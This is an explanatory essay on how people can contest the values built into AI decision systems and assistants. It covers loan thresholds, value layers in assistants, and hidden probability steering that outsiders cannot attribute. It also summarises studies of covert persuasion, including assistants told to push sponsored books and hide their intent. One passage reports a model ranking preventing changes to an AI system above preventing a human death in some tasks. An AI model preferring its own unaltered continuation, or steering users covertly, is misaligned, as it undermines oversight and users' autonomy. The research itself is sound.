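# Contesting the values built into AI systems: contestability and reciprocity for the people affected

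## What it means to contest the values in an AI system

Contestability means that the people affected by an artificial intelligence (AI) system can challenge it and the institution behind it, and that someone is obliged to respond. Contestation is the challenge itself, a demand made to those responsible about a decision, a system or the values behind it. Both ideas are older than AI, since people have long appealed against court judgments and complained about officials. They matter for AI because banks, public agencies and schools let software make or shape decisions about people, and many people now take personal questions to AI assistants. Both kinds of system are value-laden, meaning that they embody choices about what matters more, which reasonable people could make differently. Developers (the organisations that build the systems) and deployers (the organisations that put them to use)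 make those choices, and the people affected usually have no part in them.

Everyone grows up in a culture whose values they did not choose, but people can openly dispute those values with each other, and cultures change partly because they do. It is much less clear that people can notice, question and change the values in an AI system, and this may depend on whether the system refuses loans or gives advice.

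### Two examples

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank uses a decision system, which is software that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person. The software estimates the probability that she will repay, and the bank turns her down because the estimate is below its threshold. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, though she never used the software and may not know it exists.

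A man is offered a better-paid job in another city, but his partner wants to stay. He asks for advice from an AI assistant built on a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it). Suppose the assistant discusses salary and career prospects and treats the partner's wish as a difficulty to handle with tact. It could instead have started with the couple's life together and asked what the money was for. Both replies could be free of false statements and still differ in how much weight they give his career against the relationship. Nobody has refused the man anything, and he is free to ignore the advice. But the advice also affects his partner, who may end up moving and took no part in the conversation.

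### Four things a person can contest

The loan applicant could object to the facts the bank used, to the output, to the rule or value behind it, or to the use of the system at all. Notation from *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) helps distinguish these objections. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The bank cannot observe *y*. It has a record x̃ of her income, debts and so on, which may differ from the true values *x*. From this record, a model estimates the probability p̂(x̃) that she would repay, and the bank lends only if p̂(x̃) exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose τ is 0.90 and the applicant's estimate is 0.86.

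She may find that the bank's record still shows a debt she paid off last year. Her objection is then to the facts, because x̃ is not *x*. The bank corrects the entry and reruns the model, the estimate rises to 0.93, and she gets her loan without anyone having to discuss lending policy.

The output may also be wrong even when the record is accurate. The model may draw the wrong estimate from her features, when a better model would have put her above the threshold. Freiesleben and his co-authors call such a decision epistemically incorrect. Or 0.86 may be a fair estimate for people with her features, but she is one of those who would repay, perhaps because she has a signed job contract that the bank never asked about. They call this decision normatively incorrect, because the bank means to lend to people who will repay and has failed to do so.

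Suppose the record and the estimate are both right. Of a hundred applicants like her, about 86 would repay, and the bank refuses all hundred. A threshold of 0.90 means the bank would rather turn away up to nine good borrowers than accept one who defaults. No data can show that this trade-off is right. Freiesleben and colleagues treat setting the threshold as an ethical decision because it determines which mistakes the bank is willing to make. The applicant might think the bank is too cautious. She might also object to the choice of inputs, for instance if her neighbourhood's default rate counts against her. With either objection, she is contesting the rule or the value behind it.

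Finally, she might argue that a bank should not leave such decisions to software at all. Lowering the threshold τ would get her the loan but would not address this objection. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) lists outright rejection of AI as a practice of contestation.

Each kind of challenge calls for a different remedy: a corrected record, a new decision for one person, a new rule for every applicant, or the withdrawal of the system. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), an analysis of real disputes, finds that people challenge a system's decision rules and variables as well as its contexts and purposes. They also challenge institutional practices, such as a failure to disclose that AI is in use. Those complaints concern the organisation's conduct and can accompany a demand for any of the four remedies.

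Freiesleben and his colleagues acknowledge objections to values but set them aside, for a sensible reason. Most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant has to persuade the bank, and a bank that takes its own principles seriously should concede when someone proves that it has broken them. An applicant who disputes the threshold can't persuade the bank this way, because the bank has followed its principles and she objects to those principles.

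The same distinction applies to the man with the job offer, though less neatly. If the assistant wrongly assumed that his partner could work from anywhere, he can correct it in the next message, and if he dislikes the advice, he can ask for something else. Both are easier than anything the loan applicant can do, but they affect only his own conversation. Anyone else who brings the same dilemma gets the same weighting of career against relationship, and to contest that weighting he would have to reach the developer. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2026) makes a similar distinction for systems built to make moral decisions, between ethical grounds for a challenge and "epistemological" ones, where the information was false, missing or biased.

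### Neighbouring ideas

Researchers disagree about how much the word contestability should cover. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue for a narrow definition, in which a decision is contestable when the decision subject receives information strong enough to support a demand that the organisation revoke it. They treat whether a bank should use the model at all, and whether its rules are fair to the whole population of applicants, as questions of justification. They separate the two because a person fighting one refusal needs different information from a public that wants to know whether a model is fit for use. The burden of proof also differs, since the decision subject has to find the error in her own case, while developers and authorities have to show that the model is reliable. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable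 AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, use a broader definition that includes the power to influence a system's future decisions.

The broad sense is more useful for disputes about values. The narrow definition barely covers the applicant who accepts her estimate but disputes the threshold, and it excludes the man with the job offer, because in his case there is no decision to revoke. Huang and Grote's warning still holds. Evidence that wins one kind of challenge may be worthless in another, which is a good reason to distinguish the four objects.

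Contestability is closely related to explanation. An explanation tells the applicant why the bank refused her, and without one she may have no basis for an argument, but it doesn't give her anyone to argue with. Moreira and her co-authors describe the difference as one between understanding and action. Mulligan argues in *Shaping Our Tools* that contestability has distinct advantages over transparency and explainability as a policy aim, using software that supports doctors' decisions as the main case.

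Recourse is advice on what a person can change about herself to get a different decision next time. The bank might tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan had her income been $5,000 higher. If she takes this as recourse, she accepts the refusal and looks for a better-paid job. Contestation starts from the suspicion that the refusal was wrong. Huang and Grote point out that the two require nearly opposite information. Useful recourse concerns things a person can change, whereas the strongest ground for a challenge is often that the decision relied on something she cannot change and that should never have counted, such as her race or age. They add that recourse implicitly assumes that it is up to her to change. That assumption is misleading if the fault lies in the bank's rule.

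Human oversight lets someone working for the organisation check or override the system. The applicant may never hear of this person, who may share all of the bank's priorities. Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) lists oversight and channels for contestation as separate duties. In a submission to the Australian government, the academics Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller argued that people should have a right to human review even when a human made the final decision with the software's help.

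Consent comes before the decision and does not settle whether the decision was right. European data protection law reflects this by letting people contest certain automated decisions even after consenting to them. Participation can also come before the decision. Developers might invite a sample of future applicants to help design the lending system, as the legal scholar Marco Almada has proposed, partly to reduce the need for later challenges. This is already contestation if the participants can dispute design choices and get an answer, but only consultation if all they do is fill in a questionnaire. In either case, the sample cannot object on behalf of an applicant whose circumstances nobody involved foresaw.

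Reciprocity requires more than any of these. It is a relation in which each side can influence and question the other and is answerable to it. A bank, for example, can run an excellent complaints desk and still keep all the power to set the terms.

### Why contestability matters

There are two accounts of why contestability matters. In the first, it is a means of exposing errors and holding someone responsible. In the second, an organisation with power over people's lives owes them a chance to question it, whether or not the questioning improves anything. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) found both accounts in 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. A group at Monash University warned that without contestability, failing systems could go undetected for long periods. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National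 University argued jointly that contestability matters only insofar as it contributes to accountability. An individual submitter, by contrast, considered it fundamental to democracy that power to influence the lives of others be open to review and challenge. The first account is much more common in the academic literature, according to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*.

The accounts have different implications for a bank that never makes a mistake by its own standards. This bank hardly needs contestation if the purpose is to catch errors, but it would still have to offer it if applicants are owed a hearing. Value disputes closely resemble this case because the parties disagree about the standard for what counts as an error. The error-catching argument is therefore strong for wrong records and bad estimates, but gives rather little support to contesting a threshold or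 an assistant's view of careers. Most of the support there has to come from accountability, or from the idea that people are owed a say.

A third argument comes from the psychology of procedural justice. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on Tom Tyler's finding that people's acceptance of decisions depends on voice, neutrality, respectful treatment and explanations they can understand. But organisations that don't intend to change also want acceptance, and the same paper warns that they can earn deference with procedures that alter little in practice. An applicant may leave a polite hearing content because they were heard, even though the threshold has not moved.

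Contestation also has drawbacks. It puts the work on the person who has already lost out. For that reason, several of the submissions that Lyons and her colleagues read asked for audits and independent oversight as well. Discrimination is especially hard to detect from a single case. National Australia Bank raised the concern that a human who remakes a contested decision may introduce bias and reach results that nobody can reproduce.

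### How the idea developed

In AI research, the idea began with expert users. In 2017, Tad Hirsch and colleagues, working on software that evaluates how psychotherapists conduct their sessions, proposed contestability as a design principle, meaning that a person facing a machine's prediction should be able to correct it and record their disagreement. As Lyons and colleagues describe the project, its users were both experts and the people being evaluated, and the designers feared that managers might use the scores as a blunt assessment tool. They recommended testing for accuracy, legible output with confidence scores, training for users and continued monitoring. Most people affected by AI decisions have neither the expertise nor an interface for correcting them. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) therefore distinguished systems that experts can interrogate from systems that let the people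 affected object.

Australia brought contestability into public policy in April 2019, when a government discussion paper proposed it as one of eight ethical principles. Lyons and her co-authors believe this was the first framework of its kind to make contestability a separate principle. The draft said that when an algorithm "impacts a person" there must be an efficient process to challenge its use or output. The final text, the Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019), extended the protection to communities, groups and the environment, but limited it to significant impacts and changed "must" to "should". In October 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Centre revised the scheme, making contestability one item under the heading of understanding impacts. Organisations are now to set up channels through which people can report problems and challenge or question "AI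 decisions", but the item no longer explicitly mentions challenging the *use* of a system. None of the three versions mentions the values behind a system, although some submissions in 2019 had asked for a right to contest design and decision rules.

In 2022 Kars Alfrink and colleagues brought scattered proposals together in a design framework that applies contestability to the whole life of a system, from the first business case to monitoring after launch. The framework combines technical features, such as explanations, requests for human review and tools for outside scrutiny, with working practices. One of these practices is an "agonistic" approach to development, which treats conflict over design choices as legitimate and makes room for it. In *From Stem to Stern* (2024), Balayn, Alfrink and colleagues asked whether even this scope was too narrow. They cited protests against data centres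 in Chile, Ireland and the Netherlands, and noted that so many organisations contribute to an AI system that a challenger may not know whom to address.

### What a successful challenge needs

A challenge to a value succeeds only if a whole chain of things happens:

1. A developer or deployer builds a value into a system.
2. The value affects someone.
3. That person notices.
4. The person has grounds to object.
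5. The objection reaches someone who must answer it.
6. The system changes.

The procedure that Lyons and her colleagues pieced together from the Australian submissions is shorter. It starts with a decision, followed by notice, an explanation, a request for review and the review itself, and ends with a new outcome for the person who complained. That is enough to correct a wrong record. But when someone contests a value built into the system, such as where a threshold is set, a new outcome for one applicant leaves the same threshold in place for the next, so the process has to continue until the system changes.

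The loan applicant and the man with the job offer are likely to get stuck at different points. The loan applicant at least knows that the bank refused her. If a public agency had refused her, she might learn more, because the Australian Government's *Contestability* guidance asks agencies to notify people when AI has materially influenced an administrative action that significantly affects them, and to explain how they can challenge it. She could still get far into a challenge without discovering that the number 0.90 decided her case. The man with the job offer gets an answer that reads like sensible advice, and nothing happens to make him question it.

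## How values get into AI systems and who chooses them

The bank's threshold of 0.90 is an easy value choice to identify because it is a single number that someone at the bank set. But the bank made other choices before setting it, and an AI assistant has no single number of this kind.

### Choices in a decision system

A bank that predicts repayment has decided that a good applicant is someone who repays the loan. It could predict profit instead, in which case a customer who pays late and runs up fees might look better than a punctual one. Or it could predict whether the loan will leave the borrower better off, which is much harder to measure. Freiesleben and colleagues call such targets the decision maker's core ethical principles, meaning only that the organisation is committed to them, not that they are right. A school that uses software to detect cheating must first define cheating,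 and a student might argue that using generative AI in an exam shouldn't count.

The data and the features (the measured properties used to make the prediction) involve choices too. The bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so a group it used to turn away hardly appears in them. Its staff decide whether to use a neighbourhood's default rate and whether to ask about a signed job contract. They also pick a model, and several models can fit the records equally well but give different predictions for the same applicant.

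Then someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a default costs the bank 5 and a repaid loan earns it 1. If *p* is the probability that an applicant repays, the bank can expect *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 5 from lending and nothing from refusing. It therefore expects to profit from lending when *p* > 5/(5 + 1), or about 0.83. A bank with these costs would lend to the woman with an estimate of 0.86, whom the bank with the 0.90 threshold refused.

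The bank with the 0.83 threshold refuses a man whose estimated chance of repaying is 0.80, because out of a hundred people like him, 80 would repay and earn it 80, while 20 would default and cost it 100. This calculation gives no weight to the harm of refusing the 80 who would have repaid. Suppose another lender, perhaps a public one, counts a harm of 1 whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid. Refusing has an expected harm of *p*, so the lender should lend when *p* − 5(1 − *p*) > −*p*, which means *p* > 5/7, or about 0.71. It accepts the same man with the same record and estimate. Any harm above 0.25 would be enough to get him the loan.

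Neither lender has made a mistake about him. But the second loses 20 on every hundred such loans, and somebody has to cover that loss, perhaps other borrowers or taxpayers. Counting more interests can also raise the threshold, because a default can ruin the borrower too. A lender that adds 2 to the cost of each default for this reason, and gives no weight to wrongful refusals, has a threshold of 7/8, or 0.875, and turns away the woman with 0.86 as well.

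The bank's staff can see all of these choices, but an applicant can see almost none. Staff could change the threshold in a day, whereas a new target or feature means collecting data and retraining the model. If the bank buys its scores from a supplier, the supplier has chosen the target and features, and the bank may control only the threshold.

### Layers in an AI assistant

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) distinguishes explicit from implicit ways of building in values. In the explicit way, developers write a value down in a form that a computer can process, such as logical rules or a formula that scores outcomes. The costs of 5 and 1 are an example. In the implicit way, the system picks up patterns from data and nobody writes the value down. Assistants get many of their values implicitly, in several layers. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust,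 Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes how each layer inherits the one below, and how later layers correct or cover up what came before.

The lowest layer is the training text. Most of the people who wrote it didn't know it would be used to train a language model. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that people often leave their values unstated because they seem obvious, and that a model trained on their writing absorbs these assumptions even if nobody intended it to. Filtering the text can add further choices by accident. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of C4, a large collection of web text. When its makers tried to filter out harmful content, they also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text. Murray-Rust and colleagues contrast this with Te Hiku Media's Māori language models, where the Māori community governs the collection. Most writers can only opt out or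 bring a copyright claim, and both concern whether a developer may use the text rather than what the model learns from it.

Next, the developer trains the assistant to give answers that people rate highly. In a common version described in *Value Drifts* (2025), the developer uses people's preferences between answers to train a reward model, a second program that scores each answer by how much people would like it. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly. If most raters like advice that opens with the salary, the assistant will tend to open with it, even if nobody at the company has a view on this. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, the raters in early work of this kind were not representative, and the data was almost entirely in English.

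Developers also write behaviour specifications, which state how the assistant should behave and which values it should follow. These leave a lot to interpretation. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 papers on fitting AI to human values. It observes that guidelines too often state values vaguely, so developers have to work out what a value means for each problem, and may do so inconsistently. Tzeng and Dignum describe a factory that pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. One person defends the factory for the good of the community and another opposes it for the same reason, so an instruction to serve the community would not settle the matter. Even a precise instruction may fail. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that models commonly fail to follow their specifications.

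The deployer can then add a system prompt, which is instructions that the assistant receives along with the user's message and that the user normally doesn't see. An employer offering a career-advice service could use one to tell the assistant to encourage ambition. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that these instructions take precedence over the user's. Companies conceal them, and assistants don't reliably report their own instructions, so outsiders cannot check which prompt is in use. Researchers have still reconstructed some prompts, which Murray-Rust and colleagues describe as full of statements about identity, values, safety and style.

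Product goals influence an assistant's answers through the other layers. A company that earns money from advertising or from time spent in its app could reward answers that keep people talking, or ask for them in the system prompt. Murray-Rust and colleagues list product goals, legal liability and political targets among the pressures on the teams that set up an assistant, but do not measure how strongly any of these pressures affects the answers.

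The layers differ in who can inspect them and how fast they can change:

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Developer | Mainly the developer, though a few publish documentation | Only with a new training run |
| Human ratings | Developer, through the raters it hires | Developer; raters see their own part | With another round of training |
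| Behaviour specification | Developer | Anyone, if the developer publishes it | The text at once, the trained behaviour more slowly |
| System prompt | Deployer, or the developer in its own app | Usually only the company that wrote it | At once |
| Product goals | Management at either company | Insiders; outsiders can only infer them | As fast as the layer they work through |
| Steering during the answer | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | At once, and differently for each user |

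### Steering an assistant while it answers

An assistant writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every candidate, and the software picks one. Whoever runs the model can adjust those probabilities just before the pick and leave the model itself untouched. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes the adjustment as

P′(w) ∝ P(w) · exp(λ · s(w))

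Here P(w) is the model's own probability for the word w, s(w) is a score for how well that word serves some outside aim, and λ sets how strongly the score affects the result. The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant is equally likely to open its advice about the job offer with the salary or with the couple's life together, and treat each opening as a single word. A push of λ · s = 1.1 in favour of the salary roughly triples its weight, so the probabilities become 0.75 for the salary and 0.25 for the couple's life. Every answer can still be true, and a quarter of them still open with the couple's life, so a user who tries the question a few times won't see anything that looks like a ban.

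None of this requires unusual technology. Camargo points to watermarking, in which a company shifts word probabilities in a live system so that software can later recognise the text as machine-written. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used a related method to shift values directly. They altered the internal activity of three open models as these ran, without retraining them. This shifted the models' choices in everyday dilemmas along two axes that the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, uses to compare cultures. The method worked much better in some cases than in others. Pushing along one axis also moved the models along the other, so a company that tried to adjust one value this way might well change another.

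Camargo calls his commercial example Probability Placement. An assistant could name a paying brand first more often, pair it with words like "reliable", or mention a rival's faults but not the brand's own, all without a separate advertisement to label. Camargo says the paper shows that such steering is feasible but does not establish that any major provider practises it.

Steering would also be hard to detect. Suppose an auditor asks the assistant for advice thousands of times and measures the 0.75 and 0.25 exactly. She has proved a slant, but Camargo shows that she can't tell where it comes from. If she observes probabilities Q(w), a company whose model has quite different probabilities P(w) could have produced them by setting λ · s(w) = log(Q(w)/P(w)). The exponential undoes the logarithm, P(w) cancels, and the assistant produces exactly Q(w). This works as long as the model gives some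 probability to every word that Q does. Another company could train a model whose own probabilities are Q(w) and not steer it. Both systems give the same outputs with the same frequencies, so the auditor can't tell them apart by asking more questions.

Camargo calls this the Inference Attribution Problem and extends it to hidden prompts and retrieved documents. The result holds only for someone who sees nothing but outputs. An auditor with the model's weights, an unsteered copy to compare against, or a reliable record of the settings could learn much more. She would need that record for each date she tested, because the company can change the steering without renaming the product.

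Developers face a similar difficulty. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) notes that each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so studying a single sequence cannot separate a stage's effects from what it inherited. To separate them, the study compares models trained along five paths that differ in which stages they include and in what order, an experiment that users cannot run.

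Because of the attribution problem, the man with the job offer may not know whom to complain to. The company whose app he uses can blame the model, the model's developer can blame the app's instructions, and he can't prove either of them wrong. One solution would be to make the app company responsible for the answer whether the model or the instructions caused the problem, much as a shopper can return a broken kettle to the shop without finding out which part failed. He would then know where to complain. But the app company can rewrite its instructions and usually can't retrain someone else's model, so it might still have to pass his complaint on to the developer.

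### Whose values the models express

Outsiders can still measure the values in a model's answers, wherever those values come from. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), the source of the example about the job in another city, summarises earlier audits. The audits found that commercial models' answers are closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. This tendency persists through paraphrasing, translation and instructions to play a different character, although the answers themselves vary with wording.

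*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is perhaps the largest comparison so far. It put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared their answers with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on the same ten-dimensional scale of values. The models clustered at the edge of the human range. Most were further from the country they resembled most than the two most different national populations are from each other (0.484 on the study's measure). This is compatible with a Western lean, since a model can be closest to Western countries and still be unlike all of them.

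Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models showed less variation than any national population. There is no obvious reason to expect one system answering many times to vary as much as a country of millions of people who disagree with each other. The narrowness matters more across the market, because if most available assistants lean the same way, a user who dislikes one gains little by switching. Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrowness to the way developers currently train models to be stable and controllable, which is plausible, but a comparison of finished models cannot show it.

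Survey questions can also mislead because, as *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) warns, a model may give curated answers when a question is openly about values and different ones when someone asks for help. It therefore uses ten personal dilemmas on which cultures disagree, including arranged marriage and duty to parents, and varies the language separately from the country the user mentions. *Values in the Wild* (2025) examines real conversations with an assistant and identifies 3,307 distinct values in the assistant's replies. It found no assistant values in 1.4% of the conversations and no user values in 54.9%. Part of that gap arises because the study counted the assistant's implicit values but only the values that users stated explicitly.

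It is also unclear how consistent a model's values are. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models. They asked each question both on its own and as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions like which has "better vibes". Switching from one task to another changed the choices significantly in 37% of the comparisons, while paraphrasing the question, which the team tried on one model, did so in only 10%.

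In a second experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and animals saved. The broad order was similar across tasks, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least one pair of tasks. The amount of money that a model's choices equated with a human life was, at the median, nearly twice as high in the task where it was highest as in the task where it was lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when asked the plain question.

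The study tested five models on forced choices in English, which differ somewhat from ordinary advice. Trhlik and colleagues also can't tell whether a new task changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the user expects to read. For anyone with a complaint, the cause may matter less than the fact that the preferences a model expresses vary by task. A developer could test its assistant with plain questions, find that it weighs career and relationships evenly, and honestly report this to a user whose career-advice app strongly favours career. The user would have to show that the app itself does this.

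### Why no setting is neutral

Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a developer cannot remove values from its assistant. Bias means deviation from a standard. The law can supply a standard for loan decisions, for instance by forbidding discrimination, but there is nothing similar for general conversation. Giving the salary and the relationship equal space reflects a judgement that they deserve it, and a neutral tone is also a position. The tests by Trhlik and colleagues are consistent with this, because the plain question produced a distinctive pattern of choices that was often an outlier rather than an average.

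Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a model trained on the writing of many kinds of people still reflects a particular perspective, because a particular company sampled that writing, had particular people rate the answers and wrote the specification. This is their reply to another objection, that such varied writing lets a model represent every perspective.

This argument is convincing as far as it goes, but a company could misuse it to claim that a threshold of 0.90 is as good as 0.71, or that a bank may keep its reasons to itself. Neither claim follows, even if every threshold embodies a value. The argument does imply that people should ask who chose the threshold and whether that person or organisation has to answer for it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, say that users of AI assistants inherit the assistants' values from training processes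 and corporate design decisions rather than choosing them.

Some of the values in AI systems may not have been chosen by anyone. Someone at the bank approved 0.90 and can be asked why, but possibly nobody decided how an assistant should weigh a career against a relationship, and the weighting emerged from the training text and the raters' tastes. In that case, it would be odd to demand the developer's reasons for it. But once the developer learns from an audit which way its assistant leans, it can retrain the assistant, and if the model is closed, nobody else can. Leaving the lean in place is then a decision, and users can reasonably ask the developer to defend it.

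## How AI systems influence users without being noticed

Users can ask a developer to defend the way its assistant leans only if someone has noticed the lean. The man with the job offer is unlikely to notice it, because he never saw what a different assistant would have told him. If the advice made his career matter more to him, the influence was concealed, meaning that he did not notice its source, its direction or how it worked, and could not easily have found out. Influence can be concealed in this sense even if nobody hid it on purpose, and calling it concealed does not settle whether it wrongs him.

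Noticing an influence, resisting it and being able to object to it are different things, and a person can do one without the others. Suppose an assistant advising a man gives his career more weight than his relationship. He notices the influence if he realises this, and resists it if his own priorities don't change. To object, he needs grounds for a complaint and someone who has to answer it. A shopper may see the label "Sponsored" and buy the product anyway. If the man has already decided to stay with his partner, he may dismiss the advice without noticing its slant. His partner, who never saw the conversation, may have good reason to object to it.

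Researchers have mostly measured resistance, and sometimes noticing. Their experiments hardly touch on whether anyone could object.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Autocomplete, which suggests how a sentence might continue, offers a simple way to test for concealed influence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model, and could accept them word by word. The researchers secretly added instructions to the model's input so that it suggested arguments for social media to half of these participants and arguments against it to the other half.

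Participants who saw favourable suggestions were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and unfavourable suggestions had an equally large effect in the other direction. Some participants probably accepted suggestions to save typing, since the effect was largest among people who finished quickly. So the researchers also asked everyone for their own opinion after the writing task. Of those who had written alone, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had seen favourable suggestions.

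The study reports these shifts in opinion as *d* = 0.22 for the favourable suggestions and *d* = 0.19 for the unfavourable ones. *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers are spread. If opinions followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.22 would mean that the average person in the influenced group held a more favourable opinion than about 59% of the people who wrote alone. The effect is small, and nobody could detect it by looking at one person.

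Few participants noticed the slant. When the model supported their own opinion, only 10% said that its suggestions were unbalanced. When it contradicted their opinion, 30% did, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. About a third of those whose opinion it supported and a fifth of the others thought that the model had affected them, fewer than one might expect from the results. A weakness of the design is that it allowed comparisons between groups but could not show changes in any individual, because Jakesch and his colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand. They feared that people would then stick to what they had said.

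Several of the same researchers addressed this in a larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which included two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided and another received suggestions that favoured the tests. A further group read the model's arguments as a list before writing, so that the researchers could check whether the arguments alone would have the same effect.

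People who wrote with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position its suggestions favoured than people who wrote unaided. The list changed people's opinions less than autocomplete did. Even the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion shifted. In the second experiment, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received biased suggestions moved away from their earlier answers and towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the opinions of those who wrote unaided did not shift. Science News reported in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that roughly three-quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

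Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not determine why writing with the suggestions changed people's minds. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find the model's arguments easier to recall. If they infer their opinions from what they wrote, the influence would be especially hard to notice, because it comes through sentences they consider their own.

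### Steering a purchase

An assistant that recommends products can influence users more than autocomplete does. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Their software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to an assistant running on one of five models current in early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

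| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

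Detection accuracy is the share of books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Most participants reported no bias, which gave them a score of zero. With the openly persuading assistant, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did named the right books 80% of the time.

Switching from search to chat made little difference unless the researchers told the assistant to persuade. The assistants occasionally made false claims, but they relied mostly on emphasis. They praised the sponsored books, matched them to what the reader had asked for, and gave the other books short, flat descriptions with caveats. Describing the other books negatively was more strongly correlated with sponsored choices than praise was, but Salvi and colleagues did not vary these techniques separately, so they cannot say that the techniques caused the choices. An assistant could treat the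 man's relationship in the same way, giving it one perfunctory sentence and a warning about regret.

The assistant that persuaded openly raised the selection of sponsored books about 41 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance, while the one that hid its intent raised it about 21 points. Hiding the intent also cut detection accuracy by about half. A company that hid its steering this way would therefore attract less suspicion but sell fewer sponsored books, though still many more than with a search page, at least with the models and instructions in this experiment.

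These results concern purchases, and a choice between novels is weak evidence of whether an assistant could change someone's values, such as how much they care about family. The stakes were also low. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, between 61% and 70% of participants in every condition took the dollar. Participants who had faced persuasion kept their books about as often as the others, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as a sign of real conviction. But since so many preferred a dollar, widespread indifference would explain the figures about as well, and indifferent people are presumably easier to steer.

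### When nobody tells the assistant to take sides

In the autocomplete and shopping experiments, researchers told the model which side to favour. The results are good evidence of what a company could do, but weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, which may have no such instructions. In the study that the job-offer example came from, Rahman and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use. They told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason and leaves the decision to them, without recommending anything or arguing for any value.

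Their 200 participants, all adults in the United States, went through three rounds. In each round they read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote advice for that person and filled in a values questionnaire. Besides the job offer, the dilemmas concerned a young man whose stepfather wanted him to study law, and a carer about to move out of a struggling household. AI was used only in the second round, when 150 participants talked to one of the three assistants, 50 to each, for up to ten minutes. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the three models' answers. It appeared on the same screen under the same "thinking partner" label, but they could not reply. Comparing the groups therefore separates the effect of a conversation from the effect of reading AI-written considerations.

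The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people with different aims in life and asks respondents how similar they are to each one, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The researchers divided its 57 portraits into three sets of 19, so nobody rated the same portrait twice. They then subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, because someone who gives everything a 5 has the same priorities as someone who gives everything a 3. They grouped the values into openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), conservation (CO) and self-transcendence (ST). Self-enhancement covers aims such as achievement, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. The main score was

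personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10

Each group of values is weighted by its number of portraits. A score of zero means someone considers personal and social aims equally important, and a positive score means they put personal aims first. To find the effect of a conversation, the researchers took the change in each assistant's group since the first round and subtracted the change in the control group.

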